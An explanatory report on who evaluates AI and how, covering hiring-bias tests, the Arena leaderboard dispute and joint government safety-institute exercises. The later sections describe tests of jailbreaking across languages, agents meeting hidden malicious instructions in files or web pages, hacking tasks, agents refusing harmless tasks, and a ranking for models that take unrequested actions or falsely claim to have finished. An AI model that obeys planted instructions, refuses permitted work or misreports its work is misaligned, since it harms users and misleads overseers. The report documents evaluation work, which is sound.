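# What AI Evaluation Is For and Who Should Carry It Out: Institutions Beyond the Testing of Single Models

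## What AI evaluation is for, and who uses the results

AI evaluation means gathering evidence about what an AI model or system does, or about its effects, to inform a decision. The evidence may be a score on a set of exam questions, a record of attempts to make a chatbot misbehave, or a count of how many men and women a hiring tool rejects. A model is the trained program itself, such as a large language model, which produces text. A system is the model together with the instructions, filters and other software that turn it into a product. Most published evaluations test models, although people nearly always deal with systems.

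Some evaluation is open-ended probing, but more often it follows a sequence described in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). The evaluator picks a target, such as bias against a group of people, turns it into something observable, such as a difference in rejection rates, and measures it. Someone then has to judge whether the result is good, fair or safe enough. Whether a gap of two percentage points between two groups is too large, for example, depends on what is being decided.

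### The decisions that evaluations inform

Developers, the organisations that build and train models, run the same tests repeatedly during training and keep the changes that raise the score, a practice that engineers call hill-climbing. They also use evaluation to decide whether to release a model, and several of the largest have tied that decision to internal capability thresholds. These two uses conflict. David Manheim, who helped lead an effort to agree on good evaluation practice, explains in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that a test used to guide the building of a model cannot later demonstrate the model's ability, because the developer has in effect trained the model for the test.

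Deployers are organisations that use an AI system in their own work or offer it to their customers. They have to choose a product, judge whether it fits a task and later decide whether to keep it. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, say that managers want to know such things as whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework, whether employees rely on it so much that their own skills fade, and whether it shifts liability onto front-line workers. A manager cannot learn any of this from an exam score. Even a figure that seems practical, such as an 11% rate of invented facts, is of little use to a manager who does not know which tasks and users it came from.

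Regulators use evaluations to decide which models fall under stricter rules, to check that companies follow those rules, and to spot problems early. In the map of the field in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), regulators see leaderboards, technical reports, audits and incident reports, but they cannot directly observe what a model can do or whether its users are satisfied. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), a statement by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, draws a useful distinction for regulators between checking whether a system performs as its maker claims and testing it against criteria that do not depend on those claims. Checking claims yields a yes-or-no finding more easily, and consumer protection law already gives authorities a remedy against false claims. However, a company can make this kind of check easier to pass by claiming less.

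Insurers need to price risk, so they want to know how often a system will cause a loss and how large the loss will be. Members of the public must decide whether to trust a service, often one that somebody else chose for them. Economists call a product whose quality the buyer cannot assess directly a credence good. Dave and colleagues apply the term to AI, where people rely on published scores because they have little other information. Investors follow the same scores, so a high score is valuable to a developer even if it reflects nothing a user would notice.

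### One model in two firms

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the need for outside evaluation depends on how a model is used, and not on the model alone. In its example, one firm uses a language model to draft emails and another uses the same model to screen job applicants. The screening may call for an independent check, but the emails do not. The table shows what each party would need to know in the two firms, and how much of that a test of the model alone provides.

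| Party | Needs to know about the emails | Needs to know about the screening | What a model test supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the new version writes better than the last | Whether a candidate's name changes the model's answer | Most of it, for the version and prompts in the test |
| Deployer | Whether staff save time once they have corrected the drafts | Whether good candidates reach the shortlist, and how far recruiters defer to the ranking | A first comparison between products |
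| Regulator | Usually little beyond the handling of personal data | Selection rates by group for each job, and who answers for the decision | A reason to investigate |
| Insurer | The chance and cost of a mistaken or leaked message | The chance and cost of a discrimination claim, and whether one fault could hit many clients at once | A weak indicator of risk |
| Public | Whether the message is accurate | Whether the employer treats equal applicants equally, and how to challenge a rejection | Little, unless the employer discloses which version it uses |

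Model tests are still useful in the hiring case. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models on pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, written for about 6,000 real American job postings, and decided whether to call each candidate for a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. The thirteen later models showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black-sounding names, which reached 3.01 points in a small model from Meta. Among the later OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable gap.

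That comparison includes only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a reversal between generations is weak. The evidence that the bias changes from one version to the next is much stronger, and it is enough to make an old result unsafe to rely on. A developer can act on such findings directly. A firm that screens applicants learns less from them, because Gao and colleagues gave every model the same fixed prompt and treated its one-word answer as the outcome. An employer writes its own instructions, has its own pool of applicants, and employs recruiters who may overrule the model or go along with it.

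The effect of hiring software depends a good deal on how recruiters use it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a publicly owned rail operator that wants software to rank candidates for safety-critical control-room jobs. Even if every score is sound, the ranking can change who gets hired, because recruiters short of time may default to the names at the top. Measuring that effect requires observing the recruiters, since tests of the model don't capture what they do. The example is an illustration, and the paper reports no field data. The paper also shares an author, Reva Schwartz, with both *Real-World AI Evaluation* and the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

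Field data exist for an older kind of hiring software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants by how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. American guidelines treat a hiring step as suspect when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of that of the group with the highest rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all the applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which meets the guideline.

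However, the guidelines apply to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues analyzed positions separately and found that 10.6% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and that these positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because only two in five applicants had stated their race. Still, some of the vendor's clients have a legal problem that the average over all employers does not show. The vendor can reasonably monitor that average, but an individual employer shouldn't rely on it.

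Automated screening can also cause more applicants to be rejected everywhere they apply than chance would produce, and an employer cannot detect this by auditing only its own screening. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than would be expected by chance. Language models may have a similar effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated twenty firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, the share was around 20%. A labour regulator would want to know about this effect, as would an insurer that covers several of those employers.

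More funding can help with the cost and effort of building a bigger and better test to cover all these needs, but it does not remove a conflict that Manheim identifies. Evaluators may have to keep an audit test secret so that developers cannot prepare their models for it, but then the public and policymakers cannot inspect the method behind the result.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

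The hiring example runs from the model, through the recruiters, to the labour market. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, gave this progression its best-known form in 2023 by dividing safety evaluation into three layers. At the capability layer, evaluators test the model and its technical parts, for example by checking whether changing an applicant's name changes the answer. The human interaction layer concerns people using the system, such as recruiters who defer to a ranking. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, such as many employers excluding the same applicants at once. In their own example, misinformation, a model may produce a false statement, a reader may believe it, and public trust in the media may suffer as a result. Evaluators can work at all three layers at the same time, and a good result at one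 layer does not establish a good result at another.

Under the scheme, developers also bear the main responsibility for capability evaluation, since they know most about what they build. Companies that build applications on top of a model are best placed to study human interaction, because they can see how customers behave. Governments, civic groups and other third parties are often best placed to assess systemic impact, because they have specialist knowledge, access to public data and, for public bodies, a duty to consider the long term. Weidinger and colleagues add that these responsibilities overlap and that outsiders have good reasons to test capabilities too.

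This division is based on knowledge and access, and it mostly ignores incentives. A developer knows its model best but also has the most to lose from a bad result. The evaluators who need access also don't always have it. The evidence that some applicants were rejected everywhere was in a private company's records, and Bommasani and colleagues could study it only because pymetrics signed an agreement to share the data without having a veto over their findings.

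Evaluators have also spread their work very unevenly across the layers. A follow-up article, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), cites a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. The count is now three years old, and these shares may have grown.

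### Six traditions with one vocabulary

Part of the imbalance comes from the habits of separate research communities. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 125 papers into six traditions by their goals, methods and culture. Benchmarking, with 57% of the papers, compares systems by giving them all the same standard tasks. It works well until the questions leak into the training data. A second tradition, known to its members as "evals", accounts for 10% and looks for the worst case. Its testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, often by acting as attackers (red-teaming). These tests can provide solid evidence that a system has a flaw, but little evidence that it has none.

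Two of the traditions draw on psychology. Construct-oriented work (12%) infers an underlying ability from the pattern of a system's answers, much as an intelligence test does, while exploratory work (14%) designs tasks to test a hypothesis about how a system reasons. Another tradition, called test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV, 8%), comes from engineering and seeks guarantees about how a system such as a self-driving car will behave. Such guarantees are hard to give for language models because nobody fully understands how they work. Studies of real-world impact measure what changes when people use a system, sometimes through randomised trials. These studies come closest to answering a deployer's questions, but Burden and colleagues found four (3%). The researchers picked their papers for variety and counted a few twice, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the whole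 field.

The traditions use the same terms to mean different things. Developers and regulators often use "capability evaluation" to mean a test of whether a model is safe to release, so a high score for a dangerous skill is bad news. A company that wants to automate a task uses the phrase to mean a test of whether the model can do the job, so it hopes for a high score. Burden and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in the EU's AI Act. Article 51 refers to evaluation as a way of measuring whether a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties for its developer. Article 55 lists evaluation among those duties, as a way of identifying and reducing risks. When a hiring manager reads that a model "passed its evaluations", this may mean that testers failed to get its help with a cyberattack, which has no bearing on how the model ranks candidates.

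### The evaluation boundary

One remedy for such misreadings is to state exactly what a result covers. The evaluation boundary is the version, use, setting and population to which a finding applies, and outside which it does not. Kalkar and colleagues would have every finding record the following:

- the version of the system, with its components and its connections to other software;
- its purpose, and the uses that the finding permits or excludes;
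- the people who operate it, the people it affects, and the decisions that humans keep for themselves;
- the data and outside tools that influence its results;
- the controls and oversight that the evaluator took into account;
- whatever the evaluator left out, and how the omission limits the conclusion.

On this view, a finding applies to a particular service or decision process, not to a company, brand or family of models. A favourable finding about one employer's hiring tool would not carry over to a second employer with different applicants. The finding would also need review as soon as the vendor replaced the underlying model, and the results from Gao and colleagues show that this review matters.

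Strict boundaries are expensive, and nobody will pay for a full study of every email assistant. The leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to figures that Kalkar and colleagues cite, and each release could reopen every finding about every product built on the previous one. Even a single round of testing can be expensive. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford University, on thirty models in 2022 cost $38,000 in access fees and used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

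Kalkar and colleagues respond by proposing to reserve independent evaluation for uses where the possible harm is severe or hard to reverse, where the people affected are many or vulnerable, or where existing oversight falls short. For other uses, they would often accept a company's own tests. They belong to organisations active in AI evaluation and have an interest in demand for it, which gives some weight to their view that many uses don't need an outside evaluator. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest article on the website of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, calls for a balance between standard and tailored tests, with different evaluations for companies that develop models and companies that deploy them. The two proposals are compatible, since many parties can share the cost of a common model test and reserve expensive local studies for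 uses like hiring. Such arrangements amount to ecosystem-level evaluation, which serves several kinds of user at once and covers systems in use and their wider effects as well as single models.

### Roles, and six questions to ask

Sharing evidence among many users requires some division of labour. A standard-setter writes the criteria and describes acceptable methods, and an evaluator applies them. The evaluated company, which may be a developer or a deployer, provides the system and information about it, and a payer covers the cost. An accreditor confirms that the evaluator, or a certification body, is competent and impartial. A regulator decides the legal consequences of the finding. An evaluator counts as independent when the evaluated company neither controls it nor makes its payment depend on a particular result.

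One organisation can hold several of these roles. A developer that tests its own model before release usually chooses the criteria, runs the tests, pays for them and decides what to publish, with no accreditor involved. For steering training this is quick and quite adequate. It is a much weaker basis for an insurer's price or an applicant's trust, and Kalkar and colleagues would therefore split the roles among separate bodies. Separation has costs of its own, in money, delay and access to confidential information, so its value depends on who relies on the result. Six questions make it possible to compare arrangements as different as a public leaderboard and a city law:

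1. Whose decision does the evidence inform? An arrangement can examine developers closely and still produce nothing that a deployer can use.
2. What method produces the evidence, and within what boundary does it hold?
3. Who sets the rules, including the score or rate that counts as acceptable?
4. Who carries out the evaluation, and with how much access to the system and its records?
5. Who pays, and can the payer choose the evaluator or withhold the result?
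6. Who checks the evaluator's competence and impartiality, and what happens when the work is poor?

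## Public leaderboards: when everyone relies on the same score

For several years, developers, buyers, investors and journalists have compared language models using the same public ranking, Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor chooses the better answer or declares a tie. By April 2025, billions of dollars of investment depended on the scores based on these votes, according to the software developer Simon Willison in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025).

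An Arena score reflects which answers visitors prefer. This is useful to a firm that wants help with emails, although its staff may write quite different prompts from Arena's visitors, many of whom are programmers. A firm that screens job applicants learns very little from it, because no visitor sees how a model treats a whole pool of candidates.

### How votes become a ranking

Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also used to rank players in sports and online games. A simple count of wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The method assigns each model a positive strength, and the chance that model A beats model B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, A should win three votes out of four. Arena's software finds the strengths that best fit all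 the votes and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of the time.

The ranking is reliable only if the votes give a fair sample of each model's performance. It also requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C, and that a chain of comparisons connects every model with every other. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined how well Arena met these conditions, using records of about two million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the authors worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after a Cohere model seemed to appear in too few comparisons.

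### Private testing

Arena allowed developers to enter unreleased models under false names, see the results and publish only the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 43 when variants in Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images were included.

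Choosing the best of many entries inflates the score, because every score includes some luck. Dave and colleagues use an approximation in which the highest score among N equally good entries exceeds their true value by about σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the spread of scores due to chance. This excess grows slowly with the number of entries but in direct proportion to σ, so its size depends mostly on σ.

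Singh and colleagues estimated from a simulation that testing 20 variants would add about 50 points to the best score. A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which cannot be right under the same assumptions. They also ran tests on the real leaderboard, where two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

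Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread. In its own analysis, it estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it expected even that gain to disappear as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, about 20 points either way, so the difference between them was ordinary noise.

Arena is right that the gap between the two copies is noise, not a real difference in performance, but a developer who publishes the higher score exploits that noise. With margins of error that wide, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average, until new votes corrected it. More votes would shrink this error, as Arena says, but developers would still gain from testing variants that really differ, because the winner does please Arena's visitors more. Arena considers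 this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model.

The top-ranked model on Arena may not be the best one elsewhere, or even the one that customers receive. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to win human preference. Arena then added the publicly downloadable version to the ranking. Until then, buyers who chose Llama 4 for its rank were relying on a result for a different model.

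The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena answered that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as its systems could handle. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. Cohere had entered at least some of these models for the study.

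### Unequal access to data

Each comparison also gives developers a prompt from a real user, which they can use to improve their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. A developer could increase its share by entering more variants. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

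Arena objected that the critics had put open models' share of the data at only 8.8%, when the true share was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and the paper counts open-weight models separately. The two categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides now largely agree on this point.

To find out how much Arena data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with another language model as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data beat a comparable Meta model 23.5% of the time, the copy with 30% Arena data 42.7%, and the copy with 70% 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order, so the improvement did not extend to general knowledge.

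Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so results on it are not evidence about Arena itself. The researchers had chosen it because its results correlate closely with Arena's rankings. But a correlation among existing models may weaken once a developer trains on similar prompts. The experiment therefore supports the general concern about training for the test better than it supports any estimate of how many places a developer could gain on Arena.

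This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Arena should be less vulnerable to this problem than a fixed exam, because visitors keep writing new prompts. But 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025, which gives an advantage to developers with a large sample of the previous month's prompts.

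Older models can also end up with misleading ratings. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the mix of prompts was changing; the share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that leaves the comparisons keeps a rating based on the old mix. In a small simulation with four models, removing one changed the order of the other three.

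### What Arena has changed

Under its earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena sent the developer of an unreleased model the result privately, along with up to 20% of the votes. After the criticism, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* introduced a "provisional" label for developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena began putting a "preliminary" label on every model it had tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes came in.

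Arena's April 2026 rules address the problem with Llama 4. Arena now removes a model from the ranking if the developer does not release it within two weeks of the score. The developer must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and give Arena access for at least 30 days. Arena has also begun to publicly explain changes to its methods, as it did in October 2026 when it redefined a score for how reliably AI agents use a computer's command line.

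These changes make it more likely that a score describes the model people can use. They don't include Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, which was to require developers to publish the scores of variants they discard. The researchers also proposed a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time per developer. In its reply, Arena defended publishing results only for publicly available models. Arena could settle much of the argument by publishing each model's score before and after the fresh votes, since the average drop would show how much selection had inflated the ratings.

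Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June. It sells detailed evaluations to AI developers, so the companies it ranks can also be its customers. It has added a ranking for alignment, including whether a model takes actions nobody requested or falsely claims to have finished a task. Arena sets the rules for all these rankings, unpaid visitors supply the votes, and the most thorough outside check so far came from researchers at a competitor of the top-ranked companies.

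### A simulated market for AI models

A common remedy for training to the test is to keep the questions private, though Manheim points out that this reduces transparency. *Benchmark Inflation*, a 2024 study by Jacob Haimes and colleagues, compared models' scores on public questions with their scores on new questions of the same kind. Some models scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public ones, so private questions should produce more accurate scores.

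In October 2026 Dave and colleagues, at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, used a simulation to study how private items would affect a whole market. The simulation includes developers, an evaluator, consumers, a regulator, funders and the media. Six fictional developers compete for 51 consumer segments, made up of three patterns of behaviour for each of 17 types of use, such as software development or healthcare. The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. It starts with four benchmarks and adds nine more.

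Six numbers describe each developer's model, one each for reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic ability (using tools to carry out multi-step tasks). Each benchmark and consumer segment has its own weights for these dimensions. In each round, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and the evaluator publishes scores. Consumers may then switch models, the regulator may intervene, and funders decide whom to support. Developers never see a benchmark's exact weights, but they can gradually infer them from their scores.

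A new measurement is the weighted sum of a model's capabilities plus a small random error. The published score follows this rule:

published score this month = the higher of last month's published score and this month's measurement

A published score can therefore never fall. The rule mimics the practice of companies that report their best results. Like Arena's private testing, it tends to preserve scores that were high partly by luck.

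Satisfaction is the same kind of weighted sum, but with the consumers' weights. The gap is the published score minus consumers' average satisfaction, where the average gives more weight to large segments and to those whose needs resemble what the benchmark measures. If the gap is positive, the score overstates these consumers' average satisfaction.

An example with two dimensions and no random error shows how a gap arises. Suppose a benchmark gives reasoning a weight of 0.8 and communication a weight of 0.2, while users give them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A model starts with a capability of 0.6 in both, and its developer can raise only one of them, by 0.2.

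| Developer's choice | Reasoning | Communication | Score | Satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Improve reasoning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.68 | +0.08 |
| Improve communication | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.72 | −0.08 |

A developer that wants a high score will improve reasoning, which raises the score by 0.16. Users benefit too, but better communication would have helped them 50% more. Even though nobody has cheated, the score overstates the progress and the developer has spent its money on the less useful improvement.

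### Why private items sometimes widen the gap

Dave and colleagues compared a simulated market in which every benchmark was public with one in which every benchmark was private. Private items measured a somewhat different mix of skills from the one the benchmark's public description suggested, and the evaluator published results on them only every three months. Language models played the developers, funders and regulator in one set of runs, and simple rules replaced them in another.

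With language models in these roles, private items narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. They widened it on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning, and did so in all ten pairs of runs. In the rule-based version, with 50 pairs, private items narrowed the gap on nine benchmarks and widened it on four.

The two-dimension example shows both effects. The model whose developer improved reasoning has capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and user satisfaction of 0.68. If the private items weight reasoning at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the model's score falls from 0.76 to 0.72, and the gap between score and satisfaction halves from 0.08 to 0.04. A second benchmark, whose public items weight the two skills equally, gives the model a score of 0.70 and a gap of 0.02. If that benchmark's private items happen to weight reasoning at 0.7, the score rises to 0.74 and the gap triples to 0.06.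 Satisfaction stays at 0.68 throughout because only the scoring changes.

Clinical Reasoning mainly measures knowledge, but the 13 benchmarks as a group reward reasoning more, so developers have improved their models' reasoning. The private items shift some of the credit from knowledge to reasoning, and models score higher on a medical test without becoming more useful to the people who need medical knowledge.

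When Dave and colleagues made a random selection of the benchmarks private or partly private, the gap shrank by only about 0.013 to 0.017 per benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change in the gap correlated with how strong models already were in the benchmark's main skill, at about −0.7 across 11 benchmarks in both versions of the simulation. The stronger the models were in that skill, the more their scores tended to fall once private items moved credit elsewhere.

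Between 93% and 96% of the change in the rule-based runs came from scoring the same capabilities with different weights. Developers in the simulation built almost the same models whether the tests were public or private, so private tests mostly gave buyers different scores for much the same models. This weakens one common argument for private tests, that they push developers towards improvements users will notice.

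Several checks support this explanation. When the researchers kept the delayed reporting but gave private items the same weights as public ones, each benchmark widened in 40% to 70% of runs, close to chance. Recalculating the final scores with the private weights predicted the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks. Smaller sets of runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 showed a pattern similar to that of the main runs, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

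In other checks, the list of affected benchmarks changed with the setup. When the researchers added a test of specialist knowledge at the start of the rule-based version, Clinical and Legal Reasoning no longer widened in any run, but Instruction Following still did. When they measured satisfaction only among the consumers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening.

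### How far to trust the simulation

Even with invented numbers, the simulation does show that private items do not necessarily bring scores closer to what users experience, because one consistent counterexample is enough. It also gives evaluators a reason to check whether their private items reward a different mix of skills from the one they advertise, and whether that mix favours what developers are already good at.

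The simulation cannot identify which real benchmarks have this problem or predict how large the effect would be. Dave and colleagues chose the weights of the benchmarks and of their private items by hand. They based consumers' needs on evidence about what different professions use AI for, but set the exact values by their own judgement. They also made the direction of research depend 80% on what developers believe the benchmarks reward and 20% on signals about users. The simulation therefore assumes a good deal of Goodhart's law. The researchers are open about these choices and describe the work as a way to generate hypotheses.

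Using language models as actors adds limited evidence. The reasons they give for a company's decisions are plausible but may repeat what they have read about such companies, and earlier research found that they vary less than real people do. The two versions of the simulation agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on how the language models reason. But both versions use the same scoring formula, so their agreement isn't evidence that the formula is realistic. The instructions to the simulated developers also didn't include working out and exploiting the private weights, which a real company might well try.

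A real test would check the same models' public and private scores against the experience of people who use those models for a known purpose. Arena's votes could supply only part of that evidence, because a visitor who prefers an answer on the website may never find out whether it worked.

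## Governments testing together: the joint exercises of the AI safety institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and develop methods for doing so. Unlike Arena, which applies one method to every model it ranks, the institutes each started with their own way of working. Their international network dates from November 2024 and has published three joint testing exercises. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

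The institutes ran the joint exercises to learn how to test models, not to decide whether any model was safe to release. The results were therefore more useful to the evaluators than to developers, buyers or regulators.

### Three governments and one arithmetic test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that leading models had already largely mastered. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Even so, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* records an accuracy of 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in the UK and 96.4% in the US.

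The institutes exchanged code and went through the model's answers together. The differences came from the software that extracted the final answer from the text, and from limits on how long the model could reason. After the institutes aligned their code, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%. An institute testing alone might never have noticed the problem, and an error of six points is large enough to reorder competing models or move one across a threshold. Catching such errors is probably the best reason for governments to share tests.

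The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test. The British institute gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent time tuning the prompt to the test, and got 82.7. All three scores are valid, but they suit different purposes. A buyer whose staff type in quick questions might need the lowest score, while a regulator worried about what a determined user could get out of the model would need the highest.

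The need to test models in different languages is another reason to cooperate. The American institute also gave the model an exam in fourteen languages, and it did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. But the worked examples were all in English, which may explain part of the gap.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

The second exercise, from February 2025, mainly tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. The institutes prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. Reviewers at the institutes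 then judged the answers, each institute covering one to three languages.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the reviewers found, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and jailbreaking was the weakest area. The pattern reversed for privacy, where English scored below the best other language by about 8 points for one model and about 14 for the other.

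The institutes also tried using a third language model as an automated judge, since human review of thousands of answers is slow. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice. An earlier summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), had identified Telugu and Farsi as languages with little training data. Japanese has plenty, so scarce data cannot fully explain the disagreement between the judge and the human reviewers.

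Local reviewers also caught problems that no score would show. Some prompts tested whether a model would help infringe copyright, including the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer was legal there.

The UK led a separate part on cybersecurity, which tested Mistral Large on a French benchmark and on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The network's summary gives no scores for this part, only lessons about method. The main lesson was that agreeing on software and prompts beforehand made the results much quicker to review than in the pilot.

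### Testing agents

In July 2025 the institutes moved on to testing tool-using agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were open requests for help with a crime. Others were harmless requests, but either a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the request omitted information the agent should have asked for.

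*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. Only some of the failures were dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it couldn't work the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in this kind of technical failure. The pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, and a firm could not use it to choose a product even if the institutes had named the models.

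Automated scoring was less reliable than in the second exercise. Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, with the highest rates generally in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The reviewers passed only about 35% of the runs, so a judge that failed every run would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time, less than the weaker judge's highest rate of 41%. That judge's developer says the model supports only English. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless.

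For the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU institutes gave two open models 119 hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most, while rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no clear effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before the test cut it off barely helped. But in 2026 UK AISI, the British institute, found that evaluators need to let recent models process large amounts of text to see what they can do in cybersecurity, so findings about how to test may not hold for newer models.

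In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus, while *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) emphasizes the removal of "safety". The network's work since then fits the new name. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state an evaluation's purpose before designing it. The members had not yet agreed how to test whole systems instead of models. By July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they had completed their first guidance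 for third-party evaluators.

### Designing a test and controlling it

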